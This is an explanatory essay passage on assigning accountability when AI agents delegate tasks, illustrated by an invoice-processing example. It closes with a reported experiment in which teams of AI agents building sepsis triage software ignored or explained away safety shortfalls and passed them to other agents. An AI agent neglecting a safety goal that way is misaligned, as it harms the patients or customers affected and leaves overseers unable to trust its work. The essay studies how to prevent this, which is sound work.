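Tomašev and colleagues want accountability to transfer with authority, even when one agent delegates to another. An agent can't be fully accountable, but their proposal is still useful as a list of what a safe handoff requires.

Before handing over a task, the delegator must be able to check the result. If it can't, it should split the task into smaller ones until it can, an approach called *contract-first decomposition*. The delegator then gives the second agent only the permissions that the smaller task needs. If the second agent hands work to a third, it monitors the third agent and sends the delegator a signed report. The original delegator relies on the second agent's ability to monitor the third instead of watching the third directly.

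Suppose the invoice agent gives the search for past payments to a second agent. The search agent can read the payments archive but can't send money, and it must return the number it searched for along with the result. The invoice agent compares that number with the bill. If the search agent types 20471 instead of 20417, the invoice agent finds that the numbers don't match before the manager sees the invoice.

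A contract that required only a signed statement that the search was complete would not have caught this, because the statement would have been true. Someone has to decide what each report must contain, and that person is responsible for whatever it leaves out.

A small misunderstanding can also pass down a long chain of agents because none of them objects. Tomašev and colleagues describe a *zone of indifference*, the range of instructions that a worker or agent carries out without question. They want agents to recognize ambiguous requests and stop to ask. This would help with a bill that matches a recent payment, but every question goes back to a manager who already has 280 more invoices than they can check.

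The proposal also includes automatic penalties for breaking a contract. These could work between companies, since the agent's owner would pay. But inside the invoice company, a penalty on the search agent would only move money between the company's own budgets. The paper does not test these mechanisms.

### Two tests for handing work over

These proposals don't settle which work a company should hand to an outside agent. *Redrawing the AI Map* (Hydari and Muzaffar, 2026) suggests two tests. *Verification cost* is the cost of finding out whether an output is correct, complete, defensible and usable. *Responsibility transferability* is how far the duty to stand behind the output can move to another organization through a contract, insurance or professional rules.

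If checking the work takes little effort and responsibility for it can be transferred, companies will probably buy the work as a component from whoever does it best. If checking takes a lot of effort or responsibility can't be transferred, the company that must defend the result will probably keep control of the evidence, review and sign-off. A company whose workflow contains both kinds of task will probably split it.

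The invoice process would probably split between reading the bill and releasing the payment. The supplier, amount and date are easy to check against the document, so a provider might guarantee that they are read accurately. A rule against repeated payments would make the decision to release a payment much easier to check, but the company would still have a duty to pay its suppliers correctly, and provider terms like those Treude studied would leave it with most of any loss. Better software can therefore change the answer to the first test without changing the answer to the second. Responsibility moves only when something like a warranty, certificate or insurance policy can transfer it.

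Hydari and Muzaffar also describe *rule debt*, which builds up when a company's decision rules move out of its formal systems and into informal instructions to an agent. Suppose a supplier complains about delays, and an employee adds a sentence to the invoice agent's prompt telling it not to query bills from the ten largest suppliers. Accounting software would make this a setting and record who changed it, but in a prompt the rule may have no owner, no earlier version to compare and no test. A register of agents wouldn't reveal the change, so the agent's named owner should answer for its instructions too.

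Their theory concerns boundaries between organizations, so it does not explain how to divide blame between a manager and a colleague. They illustrate it with cases from fields such as auditing and procurement but do not test its predictions.

### One person or the whole system

In September 2026, MIT Sloan Management Review and BCG consulted 29 experts, and 72 percent of them opposed treating agents as autonomous decision makers. This is the opinion of a small, selected group, and it mainly rules out the idea that the agent itself decides and should be held responsible. It gives only limited help in choosing between a named human behind every agent and company governance of the whole system of people, software and controls, because someone who agreed with the majority could favor either.

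An earlier survey of executives by the same two organizations worded the question differently. BCG reports that 69 percent thought companies would need new ways of managing to hold agentic AI accountable for its decisions and actions. That wording assumes a company can hold an agent accountable, which is hard to reconcile with the panel's majority view.

Naming one person gives an investigator someone to question and gives that person a reason to look for problems that fall between teams. The drawback is that an error can start at any of seven points in the invoice process, most of them outside any one employee's control. Governing the whole system covers all seven, but when something goes wrong, the company may have many policies and nobody who has to explain them.

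A company can separate responsibility for the system from responsibility for individual checks. If an agent processes 400 invoices and a manager checks 120 of them, the head of accounts payable would answer for the error rate and the design of the process. The employee who configured the agent would answer for its permissions and rules, and the manager only for the 120 checked invoices. If the agent paid a duplicate among the other 280, the manager would not be responsible. The head of accounts payable would have to show that the error rate was within its limit and explain why no rule had blocked the payment.

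The owner has to accept this responsibility before anything goes wrong. Tibebu and Shemtaga's theorem suggests that some responsibility may not fairly belong to anyone, but it is much fairer to assign it to someone who knowingly took the role, with matching pay and authority, than to whoever approved the payment that day.

### What happened when a team of agents had a safety lead

There is very little evidence that any of these schemes reduces errors when the owner is a person. Elsayed and Jones show that governance staff want named owners, but not that having them helps. PwC and Tencent's case studies describe procedures without results. Koch and Wellbrock say their framework still needs testing, and Wiles and colleagues recommended naming an owner but did not include one in their experiment. Nobody seems to have compared error rates at companies with and without named owners.

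The most relevant experiment used only AI agents. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked agents to build software that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions were to catch at least 95 percent of sepsis cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the software had to treat at least 27 of them. Even with no unnecessary treatment, that comes to $1,445 per patient, so the agents had to choose which goal to sacrifice.

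One agent working alone made different choices from a team of nine, in which a project manager divided the work among eight coders. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models tested, the team's software had a sepsis detection rate about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two.

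The researchers then tried different ways of organizing the team, usually with about 30 runs for each combination of model and arrangement. Agents reviewed each other's work, sometimes with instructions to look for safety problems. In one version, every coder was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system. In another, coders had to report concerns to the project manager, who decided what to do. None of these reliably closed the gap, though a group chat helped somewhat with two models.

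Naming one coder as safety lead worked better. The lead had to make sure that the finished system met the safety goal and could change any coder's files to do so. This worked with three models but gave uneven results with the other two. Teams reliably returned to the single agent's level only when they had both a safety lead and a document, written by the project manager before dividing up the work, that set out what the whole system had to achieve.

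Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the original gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the complete system, so they often missed the problem. When they did find it, they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or treat it as another agent's job. The duplicate payment happened in a similar way, because the search, the "not yet paid" label and the approval each looked fine to whoever handled that step.

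The result supports naming an owner, but it has limits. It was measured against what one agent would have done alone, and the safer software cost more to run because the goals conflicted. A company that names an owner to prevent bad payments should likewise expect some good payments to go out late. People also differ from agents in ways that could strengthen or weaken the effect. A human owner may be on holiday, afraid to overrule a senior colleague, or looking after 79 other agents.

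The safety lead had no job or reputation to lose, so fear of punishment can't explain why it helped. It was told to look at the whole system and allowed to fix any part of it. A finance employee who is named the invoice agent's owner, but still needs another department's approval to change a rule, has less authority to fix errors than the lead had. The threat of punishment might also make a human owner more careful, or slower to report the errors they find.
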